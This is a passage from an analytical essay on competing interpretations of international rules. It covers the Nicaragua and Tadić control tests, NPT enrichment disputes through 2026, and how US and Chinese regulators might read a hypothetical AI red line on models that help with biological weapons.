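The Spanish government then declined to make a formal extradition request, mainly because Argentina could now try the accused itself. President Néstor Kirchner used this decision to pressure the Argentine Supreme Court, which struck down the amnesty laws in June 2005. The court cited an Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruling against a similar amnesty in Peru. By 2007, a total of 772 people faced charges or investigations.

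Garzón had no power to overrule Argentina's courts, but his request helped Argentines who already opposed the amnesty. It is hard to say how much the request contributed, because Kirchner and many legislators wanted the same result. The correction also came about three decades after the crimes, which was soon enough to bring offenders to trial but would be too late for many red lines.

Of the four arguments, this one depends most clearly on different readings of the same rule. Regulators in two countries with different rules can reach opposite results without either making a mistake, but if they disagree when applying the same words to the same facts, at least one of them should check its reasoning. In the invented dispute, a single regulator that tested only with safeguards on would not have produced the 30 per cent figure.

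Having several readings exposes errors only if the interpreters work independently. If five regulators copy one developer's test, their agreement is little more informative than one regulator's opinion. Somebody must also act on the errors. Stith notes that an American state court may reconsider its reading of a common-law principle when many other states reject it, but nothing obliges it to.

### Resistance to capture

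Stith is mainly concerned with power. He thinks judges increasingly see interpretation as politics, so a court whose readings bind everyone could impose its politics on a whole legal system. A supervisor would not help, because it would become the new final interpreter. Stith wants constitutions to divide the power in one of two ways.

Under what he calls separation of powers, several bodies each have final authority in their own field. In France, the Constitutional Council reviews legislation and the Council of State reviews government regulations. Chile had two constitutional interpreters until 2005, when it transferred the Supreme Court's final authority over existing laws to the Constitutional Tribunal. These cases show that a legal system can function with more than one final interpreter, but not that the division prevented capture.

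Under checks and balances, the bodies review one another, and each may refuse to cooperate with a reading it considers unfaithful to the law. Stith concedes that reviewing every decision this way would cause stagnation. As one solution, he suggests limiting review to manifest errors on significant matters.

If each country made the final decision on whether models released from its territory crossed an AI red line, a developer would need to persuade only one government. Under checks and balances, other regulators could still bar the model from their markets, so the developer would have to persuade them as well.

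The risk of capture is a reason to allow several readings of one rule, because if one body is captured, another can still read the same words differently. The case is strongest when a developer or government could control a central interpreter but not its foreign counterparts.

### The debate over centralising AI governance

AI governance scholars have argued more about institutions than about interpretation. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to examine whether states should centralise AI governance. They found that a central organisation could have more political power and work more efficiently. But it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might discourage important states from joining.

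They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate. Their warning about brittleness also applies to a final interpreter, because states that had made the interpreter difficult to overrule would find it hard to replace a bad reading.

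In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Chesterman reviews, Maas thinks that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another. He considers red lines historically more effective than bans on AI techniques, but notes that it is hard to specify the harm a red line is meant to prevent.

Chesterman finds Maas's view of overlapping institutions very optimistic. He considers the absence of red lines the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain. He also thinks Maas pays too little attention to who holds power. States control markets and infrastructure, while a few companies decide what to build, which safeguards to include, and when to release. If a company releases a model before any regulator has interpreted the ban, the number of interpreters makes little difference.

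The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls incompatible national rules a new reality rather than a failure, and argues that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. Its examples are banks, drug laboratories, city governments and medical providers that adopt AI. Different rules may suit different needs in these settings, but that is no reason to read a shared prohibition in several ways. A company's skill at navigating those readings would not show that the public was safe.

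### Facts that could decide the dispute

Lahav (2008), in *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy*, proposes that judges and policymakers consider three factors when deciding how far to centralise litigation: the underlying disagreement, the cost of inconsistency and the role of political power. Applied to an AI red line, they lead to questions that evidence could help answer:

- Do governments read the ban differently because they hold different values, or because they have seen different test results?
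- Would a mistaken reading cause small, visible failures before a catastrophic one?
- Can a country with a strict reading protect its people from a model that another country has allowed?
- Do regulators make independent mistakes, or do they rely on the same developers' tests and copy one another?
- How often, and how quickly, do regulators change a reading after another body has found a flaw in it?
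- Would a developer or a powerful state find it easier to capture one international interpreter, or the national regulator whose approval it needs most?

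## Whether courts of equal rank converge, tested on state control of armed groups

Pluralists expect interpreters of equal rank to notice and correct one another's mistakes. The best-known clash between international courts tests that expectation. The courts disagreed over when an armed group's conduct counts as that of the state backing it, a question lawyers call attribution.

A state is responsible when its soldiers kill prisoners, because an army is one of its organs. When rebels it backs in another country kill prisoners, it is responsible for the killings only if the law treats the rebels as acting on its behalf. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, that means acting on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control". A strict reading of "control" lets states avoid responsibility by fighting through proxies, while a loose reading makes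 them responsible for crimes they neither ordered nor could have stopped.

### Nicaragua and effective control

In the 1980s, the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued, partly over the contras' kidnappings, torture and killing of civilians. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, and had at least collaborated closely in planning some of its operations. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, stated that the CIA told the fighters in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 told them the opposite.

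The Court first considered whether the contras depended so completely on the United States that they were in effect an organ of its government. It found too little evidence of this. The contras had kept fighting after authorisation for American military aid ended in October 1984, and it was unclear how far the United States had used the power their dependence gave it.

The Court then considered whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed the abuses. It held that even a decisive role in choosing targets and planning all the contras' operations would not prove such control, since the fighters could still commit these acts without it. The contras therefore remained responsible for their own crimes. The United States was responsible only for its own conduct, which included using unlawful force against Nicaragua and producing a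 CIA manual that encouraged abuses.

### Tadić and overall control

The question came up again at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in north-west Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges, for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, applied only if the war was international. The Yugoslav army had officially left Bosnia on 19 May 1992, but a Bosnian Serb army remained with largely the same commanders and weapons, and Belgrade kept paying its officers. If that army was acting for Yugoslavia, the war was still international. The trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches.

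On appeal, the ICTY (1999) reasoned that the law of war has no test of its own for when a group acts for a state. It therefore turned to the general law of state responsibility and held that the same conditions must logically apply whether a court is classifying a war or holding a state responsible. It rejected the Nicaragua test for two reasons.

The judges relied partly on the purpose of attribution, which is to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. They thought the degree of control required could vary with the kind of actor. A lone agent acts for a state only if the state gives specific instructions or publicly approves the act afterwards. Members of a militia obey a chain of command, so control over the group as a whole is enough.

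The other reason, which the judges considered decisive, was that courts had already applied a lower standard to organised armed groups. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had held Iran responsible when revolutionary guards forced Americans to leave in 1979, without asking whether anyone had ordered them to. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus because its army had "effective overall control" there.

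These precedents are weaker than the judges suggested. The Iranian guards were working as police and customs officers for a new government in its own country, and Turkey had many troops on the ground. Neither case involved a state supporting rebels from across a border. A German court's 1997 ruling on the Bosnian Serbs was closer, but that court was also classifying the war to try an individual.

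Under the ICTY's test of "overall control", a state must help organise, coordinate or plan an armed group's military actions, as well as pay and equip the group, but it need not direct each operation. The judges found that Belgrade met this standard, and that the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb forces were not two separate armies "in any genuine sense". They warned that states could otherwise evade responsibility by superficially restructuring their forces. The ICTY's *Tadic Case* (1999) reports that the judges found Tadić guilty on nine additional counts.

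### One militia under both tests

Suppose state A backs a militia in state B, and one of the militia's units kills 20 prisoners. The tests agree when A does very little or a great deal, but not in between:

| What A did | Responsible under effective control? | Responsible under overall control? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and armed the militia | No | No |
| Also helped plan its campaign, but had no part in the operation in which the prisoners died | No | Yes |
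| Directed the operation in which the unit killed the prisoners | Yes | Yes |

The middle case, in which a state helps with strategy but does not order particular attacks, matters most in proxy wars, because a sponsor that wants to deny involvement can limit itself to that kind of help.

### The genocide judgment of 2007

The International Court of Justice replied to the ICTY in a case Bosnia had brought in 1993 over alleged genocide across its territory. According to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007), it was the first time one country had sued another under the Genocide Convention. The only genocide the Court found was the murder of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995.

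In paragraphs 403 to 406 of the International Court of Justice's *Application of Genocide Convention*, the judges explained why they would not use overall control to decide whether Serbia was responsible:

- The ICTY tries individuals, so it had not needed to rule on state responsibility. The Court gave great weight to the ICTY's findings about the events and the guilt of the accused, but not to its views on general law outside its field.
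- Logic does not require one test for both questions. The involvement that makes a war international can differ from the involvement that makes a state responsible for a particular act.
- A state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretches that connection "almost to breaking point".

The Court accepted that overall control might well be suitable for classifying a conflict, but took no position because it did not have to decide the point.

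In 2007, the Court also contradicted the ICTY's account of the Nicaragua judgment. The prosecutors in Tadić had argued that the judgment contained two tests for people without official status, one for groups so dependent on a state that they are in effect its organs and another for particular operations. The ICTY called this a misreading and recognised only effective control. The Court confirmed that there were two tests. Complete dependence makes a state responsible for everything the group does as its organ, while instructions or effective control make it responsible for a given operation. Part of the disagreement was therefore a misunderstanding, and the ICTY had no procedure for asking the Court what it had meant.

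The International Court of Justice held in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide under either test. The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of limited but real independence, and Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade directed the massacre. However, the Court found that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the genocide and by not cooperating fully with the ICTY.

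The Court rejected overall control without discussing the precedents that the ICTY had considered decisive. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that effective control does not suit crimes that a state and an armed group commit with a common purpose. Later in 2007, Antonio Cassese, a judge in the Tadić appeal, objected that the Court had not shown that state practice supported its test.

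### Do the facts explain the difference?

Koskenniemi notes that some commentators think Nicaragua and Tadić differ only on their facts. The United States supported rebels from a distance, whereas Yugoslavia turned part of its own army into a new one in neighbouring Bosnia. Yugoslavia might have been responsible for that army in 1992 even under the test of complete dependence.

But the two courts' reasoning is much harder to reconcile. The ICJ had held that planning all of a group's operations was not enough, while the ICTY held that helping to plan them was enough if the state also paid and equipped the group. Koskenniemi presents Tadić as an attempt to replace the effective control test rather than add an exception to it.

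The two courts also reached different results about the same Bosnian Serb army. Different facts may partly explain this, because the ICTY examined 1992 and the Court examined July 1995. The Court noted that the army's ties with Belgrade had been strong and close in earlier years.

### Practice since Tadić

The ICTY reaffirmed the overall control test in 2001, in the Čelebići appeal, and denied any hierarchy between itself and the International Court of Justice. The International Criminal Court adopted the test in its first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Its pre-trial judges applied it in January 2007, a month before the genocide judgment, and its trial judges confirmed it in 2012. They used it only to decide whether the war was international. The court tries only individuals, so it has not needed a test for holding states responsible.

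The International Committee of the Red Cross, which publishes influential commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, has moved towards the ICTY's position. In its 1958 commentary, which the ICTY quoted, the Committee looked to who had decided on and ordered an unlawful act, which is close to effective control. In its 2016 commentary, it prefers overall control for classifying conflicts, because a test applied to each operation could change the classification from one attack to the next. It also prefers overall control for attribution, because otherwise the law of international conflicts could govern acts for which no state was responsible. It acknowledges that others disagree.

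The European Court of Human Rights is a better test of convergence because it can hold states responsible. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the court attributed the acts of armed separatists in eastern Ukraine to Russia. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explains that the judges found the separatists completely dependent on Russian military, political and economic support, and treated them as de facto Russian organs from 11 May 2014. The judges thus used the International Court of Justice's language of complete dependence and did not have to choose between effective and overall control.

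The two courts may still apply those words differently. The International Court of Justice finds complete dependence only in exceptional cases, where a group has no real autonomy. It did not find it in Nicaragua or at Srebrenica, although outside support was crucial to the armed groups in both cases. The European judges dealt with attribution in about five paragraphs, and Russia took no part at that stage, so it did not argue that the separatists were independent.

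Commentators already disagree about whether the European judges kept attribution separate from jurisdiction. *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, an article in a student law review, quotes a passage under which the acts of local administrations are "automatically attributable" to the state with jurisdiction over the area. On that reading, control of territory would be enough for attribution, a lower threshold than in Nicaragua. Khachatryan thinks the judges carefully kept the two questions apart. The judgment does have a separate heading for attribution, but the word "automatically" is hard to reconcile with two fully independent tests.

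### Convergence, division or a lasting split

The courts did not converge on attribution, since neither changed its test after considering the other's reasons. The International Court of Justice described its case law as settled, and the ICTY closed in 2017 without withdrawing its view. They came closer on classification, where criminal courts use overall control and the International Court of Justice has not objected.

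This practice is better described as a division of questions, in which criminal courts use one test to classify wars and the International Court of Justice uses another to decide whether states are responsible. But the ICTY never agreed to the division, since it had reasoned that one test must serve both purposes. The Red Cross still argues that separate tests could leave a gap.

The split over attribution has therefore lasted 27 years. It has caused few practical difficulties because the two courts do different jobs. The ICTY could not order Serbia to pay compensation, and the International Court of Justice could not convict Tadić. The European courts that developed presumptions of equivalent protection had more reason to adjust, because their rulings could affect the same dispute. The control cases are weak evidence that courts of equal rank converge, and better evidence that they can disagree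 for decades if neither has to carry out the other's judgments.

### State responsibility for a private AI developer

An AI treaty would raise the same question if a private developer crossed a red line with government support. Suppose a government funds a laboratory and helps plan its research, and the laboratory then publishes the weights of a model that helps novices make biological weapons. If no official ordered or controlled the release, it would not be the state's act under the International Court of Justice's test.

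The result under Tadić is unclear. The ICTY applied its overall control test to armed forces and "any other hierarchically organised group", which could include a company, but elsewhere required specific instructions for a group that is "not militarily organised". If the government publicly approved the release and ordered the laboratory to keep the weights online, the release could become the state's act under either court's reasoning. Iran became responsible in this way for the students' occupation of the American embassy in 1979.

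Negotiators can avoid much of this dispute by making states responsible for their own failure to act. Serbia broke its duty to prevent genocide even though the killers were not acting on its behalf. The hypothetical ban on help with biological weapons would work similarly, because it forbids states to "allow" deployment.

Negotiators could also divide questions between bodies. A safety institute could read "capable" broadly when deciding which models to inspect, and a court could read it narrowly when deciding whom to punish. The treaty would have to state this division, and both bodies would have to accept it, because they would be ruling on the same models. If the court insisted that the word has one meaning, as the ICTY did with "control", a developer could cite the court's narrow reading to refuse an inspection.

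## What rival states do with opposed readings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the two courts that disagreed about control of armed groups, rival states can enforce their own readings of a treaty, and powerful ones can use sanctions or bombs. They have used both in a long-running dispute over whether countries without nuclear weapons have a right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 to enrich uranium.

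Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce fuel or weapons material, and enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. AI regulators face a similar difficulty with a model that can help both vaccine researchers and weapon-makers.

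### Article IV and its link to Articles I and II

Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) from transferring nuclear weapons or helping other countries make them. Article II forbids all other parties from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring such weapons. This ban has no exceptions, so it closely resembles a red line. Under Article III, those parties must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, including inspections.

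Article IV provides that nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and "in conformity with Articles I and II". The article does not mention enrichment.

Because of that last condition, the scope of the right depends on how one reads the ban. If a state starts to "manufacture" a weapon only when it builds weapon parts, Article IV protects almost everything before that. If manufacture can include producing the material with a weapon in mind, the same centrifuges may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

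### The case for a right to enrich

Iran argues that the treaty preserves a freedom states already had to make nuclear fuel. It says the drafters had no reason to list each stage of making fuel, since reactors need it, and that Article II prohibits weapons but not centrifuges. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly insisted that others respect each state's choices about its nuclear fuel.

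Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency. In July 1968, he told a Senate committee that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it took place under safeguards, but that evidence of a weapons purpose would point towards a violation.

Later practice also supports Iran's reading of the treaty. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have all enriched uranium under safeguards, and the United States has not treated this as a breach. In 2010, the parties agreed by consensus to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies.

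### The American reply

American officials answer that a right to nuclear energy does not include a right to a particular technology. Wendy Sherman, then the chief US negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV does not address enrichment at all. The United States also relies on the article's condition. In 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had failed for years to declare nuclear material and activities, in breach of its safeguards agreement.

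Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, points out that the treaty's negotiators rejected proposals from Spain, Mexico and others that would have obliged suppliers to share the entire fuel cycle. But their refusal to make suppliers share technology does not show that they wanted to stop a country from developing its own.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. A state may be free to do something because no rule forbids it, without having a right that obliges others to accept it. Foster's testimony and Japan's enrichment plants are good evidence that the treaty does not forbid enrichment under safeguards, but much weaker evidence that other states must accept it regardless of a country's record with inspectors. The American position also has a weakness, because tolerating enrichment in Japan while demanding that Iran stop is hard to reconcile with the treaty's words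 "without discrimination" unless Iran's record justifies the difference.

### Why nobody can settle the reading

The NPT has no clause on settling disputes and no council or secretariat of its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have a dispute clause, Article XIV, under which parties that disagree about the convention's meaning must consult. They can also go to the International Court of Justice, but only by mutual consent, so a state that expects to lose can refuse.

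The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on Article IV from the International Court of Justice, but the precedent is discouraging. In 1996, the Court unanimously read Article VI as a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations, not just to hold them. Thirty years later, the nuclear-weapon states have concluded no agreement to disarm.

The IAEA has the expertise to be the treaty's lead interpreter, but it has no mandate to rule on what Article IV means. It applies safeguards agreements, and its Board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. National courts have not settled the meaning of Article IV either, because private lawsuits seldom raise the question.

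The parties to the treaty hold a review conference every five years. A final document agreed there could guide the treaty's interpretation as a subsequent agreement. The rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, but the parties insist on consensus for final documents, so Iran and the United States can each block a joint interpretation. Both could accept the wording of the 2010 final document because it did not say whether a right to enrich uranium exists.

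### Three ways around the dispute

Suppliers first restricted who could buy enrichment equipment. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should sell it only to countries that met listed conditions, including compliance with their safeguards agreements. Suppliers could apply this policy without deciding whether the treaty gives countries a right to enrich uranium. The policy came too late to stop Iran, which had already obtained centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan.

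The United States also asked individual partners to renounce enrichment. The United Arab Emirates agreed to this in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement, which lets it seek new terms if Washington offers better ones to another Middle Eastern country. Iran can argue that the promise implies a right to enrich, because a state renounces only what it was entitled to do, while the United States can present the promise as a model for others.

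Negotiators tried a similar approach with Iran itself. In 2004, Britain, France and Germany accepted that Iran was suspending enrichment voluntarily rather than under a legal obligation. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. The Security Council then ordered it to stop, which overrode any right to enrich under the NPT.

The most detailed compromise was the 2015 deal between Iran, six major powers and the EU. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges. The parties stated in the text that these measures set no precedent for other countries or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The dispute over an interim deal in 2013 had already shown why negotiators wanted such a clause. President Hassan Rouhani announced that the powers had accepted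 Iran's right to enrich, and US Secretary of State John Kerry denied it the same day.

The limits worked for a time. Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and the IAEA was still reporting Iranian compliance when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

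The unresolved disagreement over how to read the treaty made the deal's expiry dates more contentious, because Iran expected the same treatment as any other party once the limits lapsed, and American critics thought Iran should never enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The disagreement did not end the deal by itself, since Trump also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

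### From the 2025 strikes to the December 2026 exchange

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Two months later, Britain, France and Germany activated "snapback", a procedure in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 deal. Any participant in the deal could report "significant non-performance", and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called the step void, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Governments therefore disagree about whether the Council's order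 to stop enriching uranium is in force, as well as about Article IV.

The United States and Iran were at war by the time the next NPT review conference met in spring 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference failed on 22 May, after four weeks of talks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. He said a very important reason was paragraph 15, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

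Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

Paragraph 15 repeated what Article II already forbids, and Iran denies wanting a bomb, so the parties failed to apply even an undisputed rule to a named country. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames each failure on a single regional issue and concludes that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might produce more agreed documents, but the parties would say less about the cases where how they read the treaty matters most.

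The dispute resurfaced at the Doha Forum on 5 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a bargain that could end the Iran-US war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. Iran would let ships through the Strait of Hormuz again, and Washington would accept that Iran has a right to civilian enrichment. He added that NPT members could enrich up to "three point something percent".

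Iranian state media welcomed the UN chief's recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium in Press TV's *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026). The next day, Iran's mission in Vienna rejected the accompanying ceiling on enrichment. The mission said that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets such a ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Its examples of peaceful use were enrichment to 20 per cent for radioisotopes and to higher levels for naval propulsion.

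Iran is right that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment. *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Grenada Chronicle, reports that analysts think UN Secretary-General António Guterres may have had in mind the 3.67 per cent limit from the 2015 deal. If so, he attributed to the treaty a limit that the deal's negotiators had expressly kept separate from it. His claim satisfied neither side, since the United States wants Iran to give up enrichment entirely.

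### Acting on one's own reading

International law gives a state several responses when it thinks another has crossed a line. None requires a court to confirm the breach first.

| Response | Main legal condition | Who decides that the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | None | The protesting state |
| Countermeasures | A prior breach, and a proportionate response without force | The injured state, at its own risk |
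| Suspension for material breach | Violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose | For some treaties, including many on disarmament, any other party |
| Security Council action | A threat to peace, nine votes and no veto | The Council's members |
| Withdrawal from the NPT | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardise a state's supreme interests, and three months' notice | The withdrawing state |

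A protest is easy to make and prevents others from treating silence as acceptance. Countermeasures go further, because they let the injured state break an obligation it owes to the offender. If that state's reading of the treaty later proves wrong, its countermeasures were unlawful. Without a court to decide, however, each side can go on regarding itself as the injured party.

Suspending a treaty is a poor response to a breach of a red line. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party stop performing a treaty if another party's material breach radically changes every party's position. A state that suspended a ban on dangerous AI models would then be free to release one itself, which would add to the danger.

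The Security Council is the only collective decision-maker in the table, but its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can protect themselves with the veto.

The NPT's withdrawal clause leaves the most to a state's own judgment. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The remaining parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran as facing the same choice of whether to withdraw.

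A state may lawfully use military force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, but not simply because another state has broken a treaty. Israel and the United States both invoked self-defence for their 2025 strikes on Iran, so the states that used force were again the first to judge whether it was justified.

### American and Chinese readings of an AI red line

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks. In September 2026, they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two presidents then met in Washington but made no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has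 explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The United States and China could interpret that principle in similarly narrow ways. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. In 2018, China proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only weapons with several features at once, one of which was that nobody could stop them after launch. A swarm of drones that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order might be acceptable under both standards.

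UN talks on autonomous weapons offer some evidence that rival states can share an interest in a reading that limits them all less, and can converge on it. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, records that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion.

The United States and China would have more reason to disagree about the invented ban on deploying models that give "substantial" help with biological weapons, because each could plausibly interpret it in a way that mainly restricts the other's companies. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The United States could argue that publishing weights is the clearest case of deployment, and that testers must remove the safeguards. China could argue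 that deployment also includes a company's internal use, which would cover powerful American models before their release.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the model that helped 30 per cent of novices succeed without its safeguards. The United States declares a breach and stops selling China certain chips. It may not need to call this a countermeasure, since a state that has not promised to sell can normally refuse. China denies the breach, points to the same model running inside an American laboratory, and restricts mineral exports. Both governments can claim to be enforcing the red line while the published weights stay online.

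### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Each side could also seek support from institutions it trusts. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran, but not the United States or any EU country.

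The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI (Magliveras 2026). WAICO aims to provide a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, widen access to the technology, and address AI risks. These aims resemble Article IV of the NPT. If the same governments negotiated an AI treaty, they would probably want a clause protecting peaceful development, and states could later disagree about whether that clause limits the treaty's ban.

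*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the priorities of 15 AI governance bodies and instruments. It scores the emphasis on each principle from 0 to 1, then adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel 0, the network of safety institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The paper scores WAICO from its proposed design, before the signing, and compares a founding statement with detailed laws, so the figures are better evidence of what WAICO's founders emphasise than of how it would read a prohibition.

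WAICO's only organs are a Council and a Secretariat, so it has no court. The Council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, if two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 countries ratified the agreement, 17 votes could be enough. WAICO's functions include aligning governance rules and technical standards, so its Council could endorse a definition of "deployment" or "substantial".

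Such a definition would not bind the United States, just as a definition from the mostly Western network of safety institutes would not bind China. It could still shape how dozens of regulators read the ban, and let China present its reading as that of a large group of countries. WAICO might also moderate China's reading, because its other members would be exposed to a dangerous Chinese model too. Magliveras expects the organisation's future to be uncertain if few signatories ratify.

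### Agreeing on limits and leaving the principle open

The United States and China could also follow the example of the 2015 Iran deal and limit specific conduct while each kept its own reading of the ban. They could agree, for example, that for three years neither would allow a company to publish the weights of a model that, with its safeguards removed, enabled more than 20 per cent of novices to complete an agreed laboratory task. Companies would report internal models above that level to both governments. The two governments would state in the agreement that the 20 per cent figure does not define "substantial" and that the duty to report does not settle whether internal use is deployment.

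The model in the invented dispute scored 30 per cent, so no company could publish it. China would not have to accept the American reading of the treaty, and the United States would not have to admit that its laboratories were deploying their internal models.

This arrangement would be harder to verify than the Iranian one. IAEA inspectors could count centrifuges and measure enrichment directly, whereas the success rate of novices depends on the task, the volunteers and the time they have. The governments would need to fix the test in detail and let an independent laboratory repeat it. They would also need a way to protect secret models, because few companies would hand over their weights to a rival country's testers.

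Expiry would also be more dangerous. If the limit lapsed for even one week, a company could irreversibly publish a model's weights, so the parties should keep it in force until they agree on a replacement. A party that wanted to leave could give a year's notice, during which the ban on publishing weights would still apply.

Neither safeguard would bind a government willing to break the agreement, as the United States showed when it left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting compliance. The exchange in Doha also points to the risk that officials who remember the 20 per cent figure but not the clause around it will cite the figure as the meaning of the treaty. A state could then claim that the red line permits every model that scores 19 per cent.

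## Whether the strictest or the laxest reading governs developers

If the United States and China keep opposed readings of the same AI red line, which reading governs developers depends on the powers of each interpreting body. The strictest reading governs if any one body can stop a model everywhere, because developers then have to satisfy the most demanding body. If clearance from one body is enough to release a model everywhere, developers can go to the most lenient body, so the laxest reading governs.

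### What three reviewers get wrong

To see how much this matters, suppose three bodies review every new model. In this invented example, each body misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly bars 10 per cent of safe ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one body doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

If any one body can bar a model, a dangerous model passes only when all three miss it (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent). A safe model passes only when all three clear it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent), so they wrongly bar 27.1 per cent of safe models. If clearance from any one body is enough, a dangerous model is stopped only when all three catch it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 per cent), so 48.8 per cent of dangerous models pass.

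| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models wrongly barred |
|---|---|---|
| A single body decides | 20% | 10% |
| One bar stops the model | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| One clearance releases the model | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| The majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Adding more bodies makes both the strictest and the laxest rules worse. With 20 bodies of the same quality, letting any one body block a model would stop 88 per cent of safe models, and letting any one body clear a model would release 99 per cent of dangerous ones.

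The best rule also depends on how rare dangerous models are and how much damage they do. Suppose 10 models in every 1,000 are dangerous. Moving from a majority vote to letting any single body bar a model would prevent about one more dangerous release and wrongly bar about 240 more safe models. That could be justified if the dangerous model might help someone start a pandemic, but not if it is a social scoring system that an authority can switch off once it notices the harm.

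### Shared tests

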